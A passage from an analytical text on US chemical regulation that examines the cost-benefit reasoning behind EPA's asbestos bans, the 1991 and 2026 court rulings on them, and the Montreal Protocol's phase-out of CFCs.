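Brakes accounted for nearly three-quarters of the benefit and about a tenth of the cost, while pipe accounted for about 2% of the benefit and more than a quarter of the cost. A figure such as 0.32 deaths means roughly a one-in-three chance of preventing a single death, and EPA was willing to have the country spend at least $23 million for that chance. The invented solvent example also had a loss hidden within the total ban.

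The judges added in a footnote that toothpicks would kill more than a dozen Americans over the same 13 years, more than twice as many people as the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save at a cost of a quarter of a billion dollars. The comparison proves little, because the judges did not say how much it would cost to prevent the toothpick deaths.

### Why the judges rejected it

Asbestos producers and users, a Canadian mining company and Canadian unions challenged the rule. The judges refused to hear the Canadians because TSCA required EPA to consider the national economy and did not mention other countries' economies. The weighing of harms and benefits therefore left out lost jobs in Canadian mines.

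In 1991 the Fifth Circuit had to decide whether EPA had "substantial evidence" for the asbestos ban, the same test that the DDT ban had passed before the appeals court in Washington. The Fifth Circuit read the phrase to mean that Congress wanted courts to review TSCA rules more closely than ordinary ones, and it examined EPA's method step by step.

The court's main objection was that EPA had not adequately considered alternatives to the ban. TSCA told EPA to control an unreasonable risk "using the least burdensome requirements". It listed the possible measures, including total bans, limits on quantity, warning labels and record-keeping, and the judges read the order of the list as a ranking. On their reading, EPA had to start with the mildest measure, estimate its costs and benefits, and move to a stricter one only if too much risk remained. EPA had compared only the existing rules and no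 asbestos at all, and the five versions of the ban it considered differed only in their dates. It had also declined to use a workplace with the best available controls as its baseline. Measured against that baseline, the ban would have prevented fewer deaths.

EPA answered that no level of exposure was safe, and that every other agency covered only part of a product's life. OSHA, for example, could protect factory workers but not people at home who breathed dust from worn or damaged products. The judges replied that Congress had not asked for zero risk, and that banning almost any product would reduce risk somewhat.

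Producers argued that stricter workplace rules, a milder control than a ban, would cut exposure from brakes by as much as 90%. If so, a ban on top of those rules would have saved about 10 lives instead of 102. EPA doubted that employers would comply, but the judges told it to assume reasonable enforcement. Rothschild reports that nearly two-thirds of the exposed workers were in workplaces too small for OSHA to inspect, so EPA's doubts had some basis. Still, that was a reason to estimate the effect of workplace rules realistically, and EPA had not estimated it at all.

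The judges also objected to the 13-year count. EPA counted the deaths avoided only up to 2000 and called the later ones "unquantified benefits". A 20-year-old who started work in 1991 would have been at risk for more than 30 years after the count stopped. The judges would have let unquantified benefits decide a close case, but would not accept them as a "trump card" that could justify any cost, such as $43 million or more per life for pipe. Their objection to the short count was reasonable, because the ban would probably have looked better over a longer period. A longer count would have added costs as well as avoided deaths, but EPA expected the price of substitutes to fall by 1% a year.

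Correcting EPA's discounting would have made the ban look worse. The Fifth Circuit accepted the 3% rate and agreed that an agency that discounts money must discount lives too, much as Viscusi argues. But EPA had discounted each death from the year the worker breathed in the fibres, as though he died at once. If the cancer comes 30 years later, each death counts only 0.41 as much, which reduces the 148 deaths to about 61 and raises the cost per life to between $7 million and $13 million. Banning asbestos brakes still looks worthwhile after this correction, at about $1 million to $2 million per life.

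### The danger of the replacements

EPA refused to weigh the harm from substitutes, arguing that a serious and well-known danger should not continue while scientists studied every possible replacement. The judges answered that "a death is a death", whether asbestos or its replacement causes it. They required EPA to compare the dangers of asbestos and a likely substitute once a company produced credible evidence that the substitute was dangerous, but not to test every substitute on its own initiative.

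The likely substitutes for asbestos pipe were ductile iron and PVC, a plastic made from vinyl chloride, which causes cancer in people. EPA conceded that making PVC might pose the same cancer risk to an individual as making asbestos pipe, and that making iron pipe might cause about as many cancers as making asbestos pipe. In a separate proceeding, it had estimated that PVC plants could be causing up to 20 deaths a year. The judges compared that figure with the three lives that the pipe ban would save in 13 years. But the estimate covered the whole PVC industry, and the ban would have added only the deaths from making some additional pipe. Neither EPA nor the judges calculated that number.

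Brakes mattered more because they accounted for most of the ban's benefit. The judges called EPA's work on brakes its most impressive, and they thought a ban on asbestos brakes in new vehicles looked reasonable, since nearly all new cars already had asbestos-free disc brakes. They worried about replacement parts for older cars, whose brakes had been designed around asbestos. A study that EPA commissioned from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers found that substitutes might or might not be safe in these cars and called for more research. But one author testified that extra deaths from skidding would outweigh any gain in health. EPA did not estimate road deaths itself because it expected the highway safety agency to regulate the new brakes soon.

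Rothschild thinks the judges believed this too readily. Drivers in Europe were already using asbestos-free brakes, the claim about road deaths first came from the White House budget office, and EPA had found too little evidence that the substitute fibres caused cancer. She is probably right about the brakes. By 2024 asbestos brakes made up about 0.002% of the replacement brakes sold in the United States, and the alternatives cost about $5 more each. But sales figures don't measure skidding deaths, and in 1989 EPA could offer the court only its expectation that another agency would act.

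The gasket figures had a different weakness. EPA added estimates of workers' asbestos exposure during repair and disposal, extrapolated from similar jobs, after the public hearings had closed, so the companies had no chance to question them. The new estimates raised the number of deaths the gasket ban was expected to prevent from about 7 to 32. EPA assumed that more than 50,000 workers were exposed, although in 1984 it had counted 768 people installing and removing gaskets. Without the added estimates, the estimated cost of the gasket ban would have been $31 million to $39 million per life saved, instead of $6 million to $8 million.

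The court sent the rule back to EPA but sided with the agency on some points. It let EPA treat all types of asbestos as equally dangerous and ban uses not yet invented. It also upheld the bans on products that companies had stopped making by July 1989. According to EPA, this kept new uses, flooring felt, rollboard and several kinds of paper illegal, while companies could still sell asbestos brakes and pipe.

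### Did the balancing rule make a ban impossible?

EPA asked the full Fifth Circuit to rehear the case, but the court refused, and the government did not take it to the Supreme Court. For the next 25 years EPA did not attempt to ban another existing chemical under this part of TSCA. Its officials told congressional auditors that the ruling would require a cost-benefit analysis for every use of a chemical, and that some chemicals had a hundred or more uses. Many environmental groups and legislators concluded that the law should no longer require balancing costs against benefits, since ten years' work under that requirement had failed to get rid of asbestos.

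Rothschild disputes this. In EPA's internal papers, she found that the toxics office objected on principle to putting a dollar value on lives and omitted many deaths it could have counted. It ignored asbestosis and cancers other than lung cancer and mesothelioma, which would have added 10% to 20% to the toll. It also did not count maintenance workers or everyone who breathed asbestos in city air. EPA estimated the lifetime risk in cities at 1 in 100,000, which implies 1,750 deaths among the roughly 175 million Americans who lived there.

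She then raises the number of deaths avoided from the 2,279 in EPA's 1984 draft to about 4,400. Valued at $3.7 million each, spread over 30 years beginning 15 years after the rule, and discounted at 3%, they are worth almost $7.5 billion, against costs she puts at $5.8 billion. That cost looks too high. She converted it from EPA's $1.9 billion, which assumed a 10% discount rate, but if the spending were spread evenly over 15 years, the figure at 3% would be closer to $3 billion. If this is a mistake, it works against her own argument. At a 10% rate, which the budget office favoured, the benefits are $1.4 billion, less than the $1.9 billion cost.

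By 1989 the case for a ban was weaker, because OSHA had acted and manufacturers had dropped several asbestos products. Rothschild values preventing the 202 deaths counted in the final rule at about $330 million, against a cost of $450 million, so the ban's benefits exceed its cost only if EPA counts more deaths. She would include deaths among city residents, which is reasonable in principle. A later estimate by the National Academy of Sciences put their risk as high as 7 in 100,000, but the academy warned readers not to treat its numbers as definitive. Some of the fibres in city air also came from buildings and products already in place, which the ban did not cover, so it would not have prevented all of those deaths.

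Her calculation also covers the ban as a whole. Even if EPA had missed half the deaths from pipe, replacing it would still have cost $21 million to $38 million for each life saved. The evidence supports a ban on asbestos brakes, and perhaps on gaskets if the late estimates were sound, but a regulator who carefully weighed costs against lives saved would have either not regulated pipe and shingles or looked for a cheaper measure.

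A narrower rule might well have survived. The Fifth Circuit wrote that Congress had not demanded a full-scale cost-benefit analysis, and E. Donald Elliott, then EPA's general counsel, thought the judges mainly wanted evidence that the agency had considered milder measures. He urged colleagues to reissue the ban. But many staff were demoralised, and the political appointees preferred voluntary agreements with manufacturers. One of them, Linda Fisher, recalled that "people were getting out of asbestos faster than EPA could write a rule".

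The popular lesson has some basis, though. The judges also wrote that a ban could not stand if any other regulation would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Rothschild calls this absurd, since a challenger can always think of one more alternative. The phrase "least burdensome" let the judges set this test, but a law can require regulators to weigh costs against benefits without including that phrase.

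### What Congress changed in 2016

Congress removed both in its 2016 amendments to TSCA. EPA must now decide whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". For cancer, it generally looks for an added lifetime risk above a threshold between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000, depending on who is exposed. If it finds an unreasonable risk, it must issue a rule strict enough to remove that risk. EPA considers costs and benefits only when choosing among ways to do so. "Unreasonable risk" therefore no longer means the same thing in TSCA as in the pesticide law.

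In exchange for the change, Democrats agreed to let federal decisions override state chemical laws. If EPA finds that a use poses no unreasonable risk, the states generally can't restrict it. Rothschild considers this a bad bargain, because the choices that weakened the 1989 analysis are now made in the new risk evaluations. Officials still decide which diseases and people to count, and whether to assume that workers wear respirators. In its 2020 evaluation of asbestos, EPA again counted only lung cancer and mesothelioma, and it found no unreasonable risk in 16 of the 32 uses it examined.

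She has identified a real weakness, but in 2024 EPA used the new law to ban the remaining known uses of chrysotile, or white asbestos, which it could not do under the old law. Chrysotile was the only type that companies still imported. The rule covers diaphragms in chlorine plants, sheet gaskets, oilfield brake blocks, replacement car brakes and a few other parts. By then, US consumption of raw asbestos was less than 0.1% of its peak.

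The 2024 rule has a weaker case than the 1989 one if we count only the benefits EPA could put in dollars. EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024) values the cancers avoided at about $6,000 a year, using a 3% discount rate. At $12 million a life, that is one death avoided every 2,000 years, or perhaps every 800 if the cancers come 30 years after exposure, since later deaths are discounted. The ban on asbestos car brakes alone costs about $300,000 a year. EPA lacked the data to estimate cancers from several uses, did not count asbestosis, and expected millions of dollars a year in benefits from cleaner air. Judges applying the 1991 reasoning would still have asked hard questions about the ratio of costs to benefits, but the 2016 law makes that ratio largely irrelevant to whether EPA must act.

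### Chlorine plants lose their exemption

The most expensive part of the 2024 rule concerns a use that EPA did not ban in 1989. Chlor-alkali plants pass electricity through salt water to make chlorine and caustic soda, and some use an asbestos diaphragm to keep the products apart. Eight American plants, owned by three companies, still used asbestos diaphragms in 2024 and had about a third of the country's chlor-alkali capacity. Converting them will take an investment of $2.8 billion to $3.4 billion.

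EPA nevertheless estimates that, over 35 years and at a 3% discount rate, the ban will either cost the industry up to $7 million a year or save it up to $1 million a year. Much of the difference between these figures and the billions comes from EPA's baseline. EPA assumed that the companies would eventually convert without a rule, because the plants were between 42 and 83 years old and the industry had been moving away from asbestos for decades. It therefore counted only the cost of converting earlier. The usual replacement, a membrane cell, also uses less electricity and makes a purer caustic soda that has sold at a higher price.

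This result is sensitive to the discount rate. At 7% the rule costs the industry $34 million to $43 million a year, because a higher rate makes it more expensive to bring a large investment forward and reduces the value of later energy savings. The result also depends on the baseline, which is EPA's judgement of what the companies would have done without the rule. If they would have kept the old cells running for another 30 years, EPA has understated the cost.

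The American Chemistry Council's *ACC’s Response to the EPA’s Asbestos Part 1 TSCA Risk Management Rule* (2024) maintains that the industry uses the diaphragms safely, and it had asked for time to convert. EPA gave it a good deal of time. Most plants should finish converting within five years, according to Chemical Processing's *EPA’s Historic Ban on Asbestos*, but a company converting several plants to membrane cells has five years for the first, eight for the second and twelve for the third.

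The European Union made a similar exception much earlier. A 1999 directive required its members to ban chrysotile, the last type of asbestos still legal there, by 2005, but let existing chlorine plants keep their asbestos diaphragms. That exemption ended in 2025. Canada challenged France's own ban at the World Trade Organization and lost in 2001. Rothschild argues that European chemicals law has been more successful than TSCA because it makes companies show that a dangerous substance is worth using. That may be true in general, but the asbestos directive came several years before the law she has in mind. European governments banned asbestos without that shift in the burden of proof, and without having to estimate the cost of every milder measure first.

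### A ban that survived on a technicality

Industry groups said the 2024 rule went too far, while unions and health groups said it did not go far enough. The lawsuits went to the same court that had overturned the 1989 ban. In 2025 EPA began to reconsider the rule but dropped the idea in July.

Courts can still overturn such a rule, and the finding of risk behind it, even though EPA no longer considers costs in making that finding. On 15 September 2026, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, the Fifth Circuit struck down EPA's restrictions on methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers whose fumes have killed dozens of workers. The court also threw out the finding that the solvent posed an unreasonable risk, according to *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026). In 2020 EPA had found no unreasonable risk in many workplaces, assuming that workers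 wore protective equipment, but it issued a new finding in 2022.

Two months later, on 19 November, the court dismissed every challenge to the asbestos rule without considering whether EPA had been right. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026) the judges held that no challenger had proved standing, meaning a concrete injury to itself or its members that a ruling could remedy. The judges raised the issue themselves a few days before the oral argument, as EPA had not done so. They declined to say what *East Fork* would mean for future challenges.

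The trade associations had barely addressed standing in their opening brief and had not shown which companies were their members when they sued. Gelman (2026) notes in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, a lawyer's account of the ruling, that the chlorine producer Olin, the only directly regulated company in the case, had withdrawn in May. Olin could probably have shown an injury easily. If it had stayed, the judges might have had to rule on the ban itself, only weeks after rejecting a similar one.

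The people who wanted a stricter rule had a harder task than the companies. A company can document the cost of a new plant, but they could show only a probability of illness, spread across many people who may not fall ill for 30 years. The steelworkers' union described thousands of workers exposed to asbestos gaskets but named none of them. A firefighters' local cited data showing that firefighters get mesothelioma at twice the normal rate, but the judges found the threat to its members too uncertain.

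The ban therefore stands as EPA wrote it, including the gaps that unions and health groups complained about. Workers who handle asbestos gaskets in most chemical plants get no interim protection while the old gaskets remain in use. The rule also does not cover the five other types of asbestos, or the far larger quantity already in American buildings.

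## Why were CFCs phased out so quickly?

EPA took ten years to write its asbestos ban and lost most of it in court two years later. Governments dealt with CFCs much faster. In 1987 they agreed to halve CFC use, and by 1996 rich countries had stopped making CFCs for nearly every purpose. EPA estimated that the benefits to Americans would be about 170 times the cost, so even with very large errors in the estimate, the benefits would still have exceeded the cost.

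CFCs had been a safety improvement. Early refrigerators ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, all of them poisonous, and leaks sometimes killed people in their homes. In 1928 chemists working for General Motors found that a CFC cooled just as well and was neither poisonous nor flammable. CFCs also hardly react with anything. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners and spray cans, to blow bubbles into plastic foam and to clean electronics. Related chemicals called halons, which contain bromine, put out fires without damaging equipment.

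### How a harmless gas destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, where it absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, suggested that CFCs would thin it. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift upwards for years until they meet ultraviolet light strong enough to split off their chlorine. Each chlorine atom (Cl) then takes part in two reactions:

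Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom from a CFC can turn an ozone molecule and a loose oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so it can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a more stable compound. Bromine works in much the same way.

Some CFCs stay in the air for a century or more, and the damage depends on how much has built up. According to EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), emissions would have had to fall by about 85% just to stop the concentrations of the two main CFCs from rising. The harm is also diffuse, so nobody can trace a skin cancer to CFCs from a particular refrigerator.

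For ten years the case against CFCs rested on theory. An executive at DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that the hypothesis that CFCs deplete ozone was "purely speculative". The models also kept changing, and the National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of the eventual ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984.

In May 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over its Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% since 1957. No model had predicted this. Scientists later worked out that ice clouds that form in the extreme cold of the polar winter convert chlorine into a reactive form, which rapidly destroys ozone when sunlight returns. A NASA panel clearly linked the ozone loss to CFCs in March 1988, six months after governments had signed the treaty.

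### From spray cans to Montreal

Americans began to give up CFC sprays before the government acted. Spray cans accounted for about half of US CFC use in 1974. After news reports about the ozone layer, consumer demand for CFC sprays fell by more than half, and manufacturers advertised pumps and sprays that used other propellants. In 1978 EPA banned CFCs in non-essential sprays under TSCA, the law that later proved inadequate for banning asbestos, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned them in cosmetics and most medicines. CFC use in sprays fell by about 95%. The ban cost little because the substitutes were cheap and already in the shops.

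Other uses were harder to replace, and progress stopped. In 1977 Congress had told EPA to regulate anything that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the stratosphere and endanger health, taking account of feasibility and cost. In 1980 the agency announced it was considering a freeze on CFC emissions, but the Reagan administration was sceptical of new rules and forecasts of ozone loss were falling. In 1982 American delegates to international talks said their country would not have banned CFC sprays if it had known in 1977 what it had since learned. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued EPA in 1984 for failing to follow up its announcement. The settlement required the agency to decide by a fixed date, later extended to August 1988.

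International talks stalled because each side favored controls that would have required little change at home. The United States wanted other countries to ban CFC sprays, as it had already done. European governments preferred a limit on production capacity, which would have cost them little because many of their plants had spare capacity. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 therefore committed governments to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs.

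The ozone hole shifted opinion towards regulation, and in 1986 DuPont backed an international limit. When negotiations resumed that December, the United States asked for cuts of about 95%, but several European governments would accept only a freeze. The US administration was divided. The White House budget office opposed deep cuts, and newspapers reported that the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, had suggested hats and sunscreen as an alternative. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for strong action.

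White House economists helped settle the argument. Thomas Moore, a member of the President's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated in *Ozone Background Paper* (1987) that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 993,000 American deaths from skin cancer, and that a further 30% cut would prevent another 79,000. The Domestic Policy Council's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), notes for a Cabinet-level meeting five days later, called for a policy whose benefits outweigh its costs and described the costs of inaction as "potentially enormous". Reagan then overruled opponents in his Cabinet, as the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) recounts from declassified papers.

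Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. They agreed to freeze CFC use at its 1986 level from mid-1989, cut it by 20% in 1993 and by half in 1998, and freeze halons from about 1992. The treaty capped the total after weighting each chemical by its power to destroy ozone, so a country could cut whichever uses were cheapest to replace. It required governments to review the limits in the light of new science, starting in 1990.

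A 50% cut would still have let CFCs build up in the air, and the treaty soon became stricter. For the 1990 review in London, the United Nations Environment Programme summarised four major findings since 1987, all of which had increased scientists' concern. Governments agreed there to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010.

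### Three trillion dollars of benefits

EPA's analysts first estimated what would happen if no government restricted CFCs. They assumed that world use would grow by about 4% a year until 2000 and 2.5% a year until 2050, then level off. On those assumptions, at least half the ozone layer would be gone by 2100. Among Americans born before 2075, they expected about 178 million extra cases of the common skin cancers, 890,000 extra cases of melanoma, which is rarer and more often fatal, and 3.7 million extra deaths. The treaty would prevent all but about 90,000 of those deaths.

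The treaty's estimated benefits to the United States were $3,575 billion in 1985 dollars. Avoided deaths made up 96% of the total, and avoided damage to crops, fish, plastics and ports less than 2%. The estimated cost up to 2075 was $21 billion if industry switched quickly and $40 billion if it switched slowly.

Most of the deaths lay so far in the future that the treatment of time mattered enormously. EPA valued a statistical life at $3 million and discounted at 2% a year. It also assumed that people would pay more for safety as they grew richer, and so raised the value by about 1.7% a year until 2075. The two adjustments nearly cancel out. A death in 2075 counted about 77% as much as a death in 1985, whereas it would have counted 7% as much at the asbestos rule's 3% rate with no allowance for rising incomes. EPA published the result at several rates:

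| Discount rate | Value of deaths avoided | Cost of the treaty cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $43,214 billion | $60 billion |
| 1% | $10,908 billion | $35 billion |
| 2% (EPA's choice) | $3,440 billion | $21 billion |
| 6% | $54 billion | $5 billion |

Raising the discount rate from 2% to 6% removes 98% of the benefits, but the remaining benefits are still more than ten times the cost. EPA did not publish a figure for 10%, the rate the White House budget office favoured in the asbestos case, but the margin would have been even smaller.

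DeCanio (2003), a former economist at the Council of Economic Advisers, argues in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* that economic arguments played a significant part in the decision to phase out CFCs. Using the low discount rate he describes amounts to giving future Americans almost the same weight as present ones. That is a moral choice, and Howarth (1992) argues in *Environmental Risks and Future Generations* that cost-benefit analysis is poorly equipped to make it. His objection matters less for CFCs because the discount rate did not decide the outcome.

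EPA also compared the options step by step, which the Fifth Circuit later faulted it for not doing with asbestos. It estimated that a freeze on CFCs alone would bring $3,314 billion in benefits at a cost of $7 billion. The 50% cut would add $174 billion in benefits for another $6 billion, and freezing halons as well would add $87 billion for $8 billion. The only step that looked doubtful was for the United States to deepen its cut to 80% without the rest of the world. Its net value ranged from a loss of $11 billion to a gain of $11 billion, depending on how quickly industry adapted.

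The freeze accounts for 93% of the benefits because most of the harm in the baseline comes from growth in CFC use over the following 60 years. Nobody could know whether that growth would have happened. EPA also made the questionable assumptions that people would not protect themselves better from the sun and, as its totals imply, that about 2% of the extra common skin cancers would be fatal. The Kiowa County Press reported that more recent researchers, from the National Center for Atmospheric Research, the consultancy ICF and EPA, expect the treaty and its later amendments to prevent 443 million American skin cancers by the end of this century. They estimate that this would avoid about 2.3 million deaths, or one for every 190 cases. If EPA had counted only a quarter as many deaths, the benefits would still have been about 40 times the cost.

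The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, disputes the even larger benefits of $8 trillion to $32 trillion that EPA later claimed for its ozone rules. Its *EPA's 32 Trillion Negligible Risk* (2011) objects that nobody has measured the predicted long-term rise in ultraviolet light. But the treaty prevented most of the ozone loss that would have caused such a rise, so the lack of a measured rise is weak evidence that the danger was small. The group is right that the estimates come from a model of a hypothetical world. They are good enough to show that the benefits far exceeded $21 billion, but not much more precise than that.

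EPA left the Antarctic ozone hole out of its official estimate because its scientists thought the cause was still too uncertain. The hole had alarmed the public and the negotiators, but the estimate rested on models that had failed to predict it.

### Acting alone and acting together

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains the treaty mainly by these lopsided figures, drawing on the work of Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties. Pollution that crosses borders usually gives each country a reason to let others pay for the clean-up. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma when every country would gain if all acted, but each does better by holding back. Ozone did not pose this dilemma, at least for the United States.

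If the United States had made the treaty's cuts and no other country had, it would have paid the same $21 billion and gained $1,373 billion. With the treaty it gained $3,575 billion. Cooperation therefore added about $2,200 billion to the benefits at no extra cost to Americans. Acting alone would mostly have bought time:

| Expected ozone loss | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 15.7% | 50% |
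| United States alone | 10.4% | 49% |
| Montreal Protocol | 1.9% | 1.2% |

The United States would have lost its influence over the problem as other countries' share of CFC use grew. It had a reason to act even if they did not, and a much stronger reason to get them to act too.

Estimates for the whole world also favoured the treaty, though less strongly. A 1997 Canadian study, which Sunstein cites via Barrett, estimated the cost up to 2060 at $235 billion and the benefits at about $1,130 billion. Avoided damage to fisheries, farming and materials was worth $459 billion, which exceeds the cost even without counting the 333,500 deaths and 129 million cataracts avoided.

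Sunstein contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases. The best-known American estimates put its costs to the United States well above its benefits, and the country stayed out. In *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”*, Magraw (2008) replies that Sunstein plays down other differences between the two problems and relies too heavily on cost-benefit analysis. Sunstein accepts that moral commitments and interest groups can lead governments to act against such calculations. His narrower claim, that the ozone figures made agreement much easier, is hard to dispute.

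### What else made the treaty work?

The figures don't explain why the United States pushed so hard. A post on Roger Pielke Jr.'s Blog (2012) credits a coalition of scientists and officials at EPA, the State Department and the United Nations, who pressed for controls against resistance from the White House. The order of events partly supports this. American negotiators had called for deep cuts before the Council of Economic Advisers finished its study in spring 1987, so the study cannot have produced their position, though it probably saved that position by answering the budget office in its own terms.

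The small number of producers also helped. Only five companies made CFCs in the United States, so EPA could control the supply by giving each a quota, without inspecting the thousands of firms that used CFCs. Quotas would also benefit the producers, because scarcity would raise the price of CFCs. EPA expected customers to pay an extra $1.9 billion to $7.3 billion by 2000, most of which would go to the producers. It worried that this windfall would tempt them to delay the substitutes. Congress began taxing CFCs in 1990, which took much of the windfall away.

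DuPont's change of mind in 1986 is the most disputed part of the story. European officials suspected that American companies had secretly developed substitutes and wanted a treaty to create a market for them. DuPont did expect to do well in that market, and it wanted as many countries as possible to join the treaty so that production would not move abroad. CFCs were also not very profitable. But the main substitutes were not yet on sale, and EPA's analysts had to work out what would happen if they arrived a year or two late. DuPont had cut back its research on them in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely. In March 1988 it refused three senators' request to stop making CFCs, then reversed itself within three weeks, after the NASA panel reported. The threat of regulation seems to have led to the substitutes at least as much as the reverse. In Britain, Imperial Chemical Industries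 moved more slowly, but by 1990 it too saw a business in the substitutes.

Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, gives much of the credit to credible sanctions and well-designed enforcement. The Montreal Protocol required its members to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year of its taking effect, and to draw up a list of products containing CFCs to be banned in the same way. As more countries joined, a country that stayed out to make cheap CFCs would have had fewer customers. The effect of this threat is hard to test because members rarely had to carry it out, which is also what one would expect if it worked.

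Trade rules alone would probably not have brought in the poorer countries. India and China pointed out that nations with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced more than 90% of its CFCs. The poorer countries' use was low but growing, and skin cancer is much rarer among people with dark skin, so some of these countries had less to gain from a phase-out. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply. In London in 1990 the rich countries added a fund to pay the extra cost of switching, which has since provided more than $4 billion. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, which suggests that the money mattered a good deal. Every country now belongs to the treaty.

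Lopsided benefits best explain why the rich countries wanted a treaty, since many of them cut CFCs earlier and further than it required. The trade rules and the fund better explain why countries with little to gain joined.

### The exemption for asthma inhalers

When rich countries stopped making CFCs in 1996, they exempted essential uses, meaning those that were necessary for health or safety and had no acceptable substitute. The largest was the asthma inhaler, in which a CFC propelled a measured dose of medicine into the lungs. A new propellant changed how the drug mixed and sprayed, so companies had to reformulate each product and test it on patients. Governments applied each year for the amount of CFCs they needed.

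The FDA approved the first CFC-free version of albuterol, the most widely used asthma drug, in 1996. It waited until enough alternatives were on the market, then ended sales of CFC albuterol inhalers on 31 December 2008. The last CFC inhalers of any kind left American pharmacies at the end of 2013, and the few remaining exemptions elsewhere ended within a few years.

Patients paid more after the switch to CFC-free inhalers because the cheap generic albuterol inhalers all used CFCs and new patents protected the replacements. Insured Americans' average payment for an albuterol prescription rose from about $14 in 2004 to $25 just after the switch, and people without insurance paid more. CFC inhalers had released so little CFC that replacing them did little for the ozone layer. But keeping them would have meant running a CFC plant for one small product after every other customer had gone. The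 strongest criticism of the switch is the price of the new inhalers, which the government could have dealt with separately.

### Substitutes for the substitutes

EPA's analysis listed the unknown hazards of replacement chemicals among the costs it could not estimate. Two generations of replacements followed, starting with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). These still contain chlorine, but most of each gas breaks down in the lower atmosphere, and the most common one does about a twentieth as much damage to ozone as the same weight of the main CFCs. Governments always intended HCFCs to be temporary. Rich countries ended nearly all production by 2020, and other countries are due to do so by 2030.

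Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine and do not damage the ozone layer, but they trap heat. One kilogram of HFC-134a, which replaced a CFC in car air conditioners and refrigerators, warms the climate as much over a century as about 1.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The CFC it replaced causes several times as much warming, so the switch helped the climate too. But HFC use was growing quickly as more of the world bought air conditioners, and that growth could have cancelled much of the gain.

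In October 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, amended the Montreal Protocol to cover HFCs. Rich countries must cut their use by 85% by 2036. Most developing countries froze their use in 2024 and must cut it by 80% by 2045. A smaller group that includes India has until 2047 to cut its use by 85%. Scientists expect the amendment to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The United States ratified it in 2022 with support from both parties and from chemical companies that sold the next generation of refrigerants, much as DuPont had backed the original treaty.

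Some of the replacements bring back old dangers. Many new refrigerators run on isobutane, which is flammable, though they need only a small amount. Other new refrigerants break down quickly in the air but leave trifluoroacetic acid, which persists in water, and scientists disagree about how much that matters. Inhalers are changing again because the HFCs that replaced CFCs in them warm the climate. In 2025 Britain approved an inhaler whose propellant has almost no effect on the climate.

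### Recovery and cheating

The ozone layer has begun to recover. According to the scientific assessment that governments commissioned in 2022, it should return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries keep to the treaty. The Antarctic ozone hole still opens every southern spring, and its size varies with the weather, so a single good or bad year is weak evidence of the trend.

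Not every country or company has kept to the treaty. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Doomsday Déjà vu* disputes the treaty's reputation for cheap success and worldwide compliance. It has a point about compliance, because in the 1990s Russia missed its deadline for ending production and smugglers brought CFCs into the United States, where the tax had made them expensive. Russia stopped production around 2000, after other governments paid to close its plants.

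In 2018 scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that emissions of CFC-11, once widely used to make foam, had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. Measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Environmental investigators found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted to using CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal plants, and by 2019 emissions had fallen to roughly their earlier level.

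Air samples exposed the cheating after official reports had missed it for years. CFC-11 has no natural source and stays in the air for decades, so an unexplained rise has to come from factories or equipment. Stations also recorded rising levels of five less common CFCs between 2010 and 2020. Some of that rise probably comes from plants that make HFCs. Those emissions are legal because the treaty does not count CFCs used up as raw material for other chemicals.

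## Did regulators really balance costs and benefits, and were their estimates right?

Most restrictions attract far less attention than those on DDT, asbestos and CFCs. In the 1970s and 1980s the EPA also ruled on hundreds of less prominent products and sources of pollution. Van Houtven and Cropper collected 324 decisions from those years to find out whether officials behaved as cost-benefit analysis recommends. If they did, they would have chosen a restriction more often when it cost less and when it prevented more deaths.

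All the decisions studied concerned substances that cause cancer, because EPA seldom had numbers for other diseases. The largest group was 245 pesticide uses, each being one ingredient on one food crop. EPA finished reviewing the 19 ingredients between 1975 and 1989 and cancelled 96 of the uses. The other decisions covered 39 products EPA had considered for its asbestos ban and 40 sources of four air pollutants, such as copper smelters and petrol terminals.

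### What price did EPA put on a cancer?

For asbestos, the researchers assumed that EPA bans a product when

(a × cancers avoided) − (b × cost) + everything else > 0

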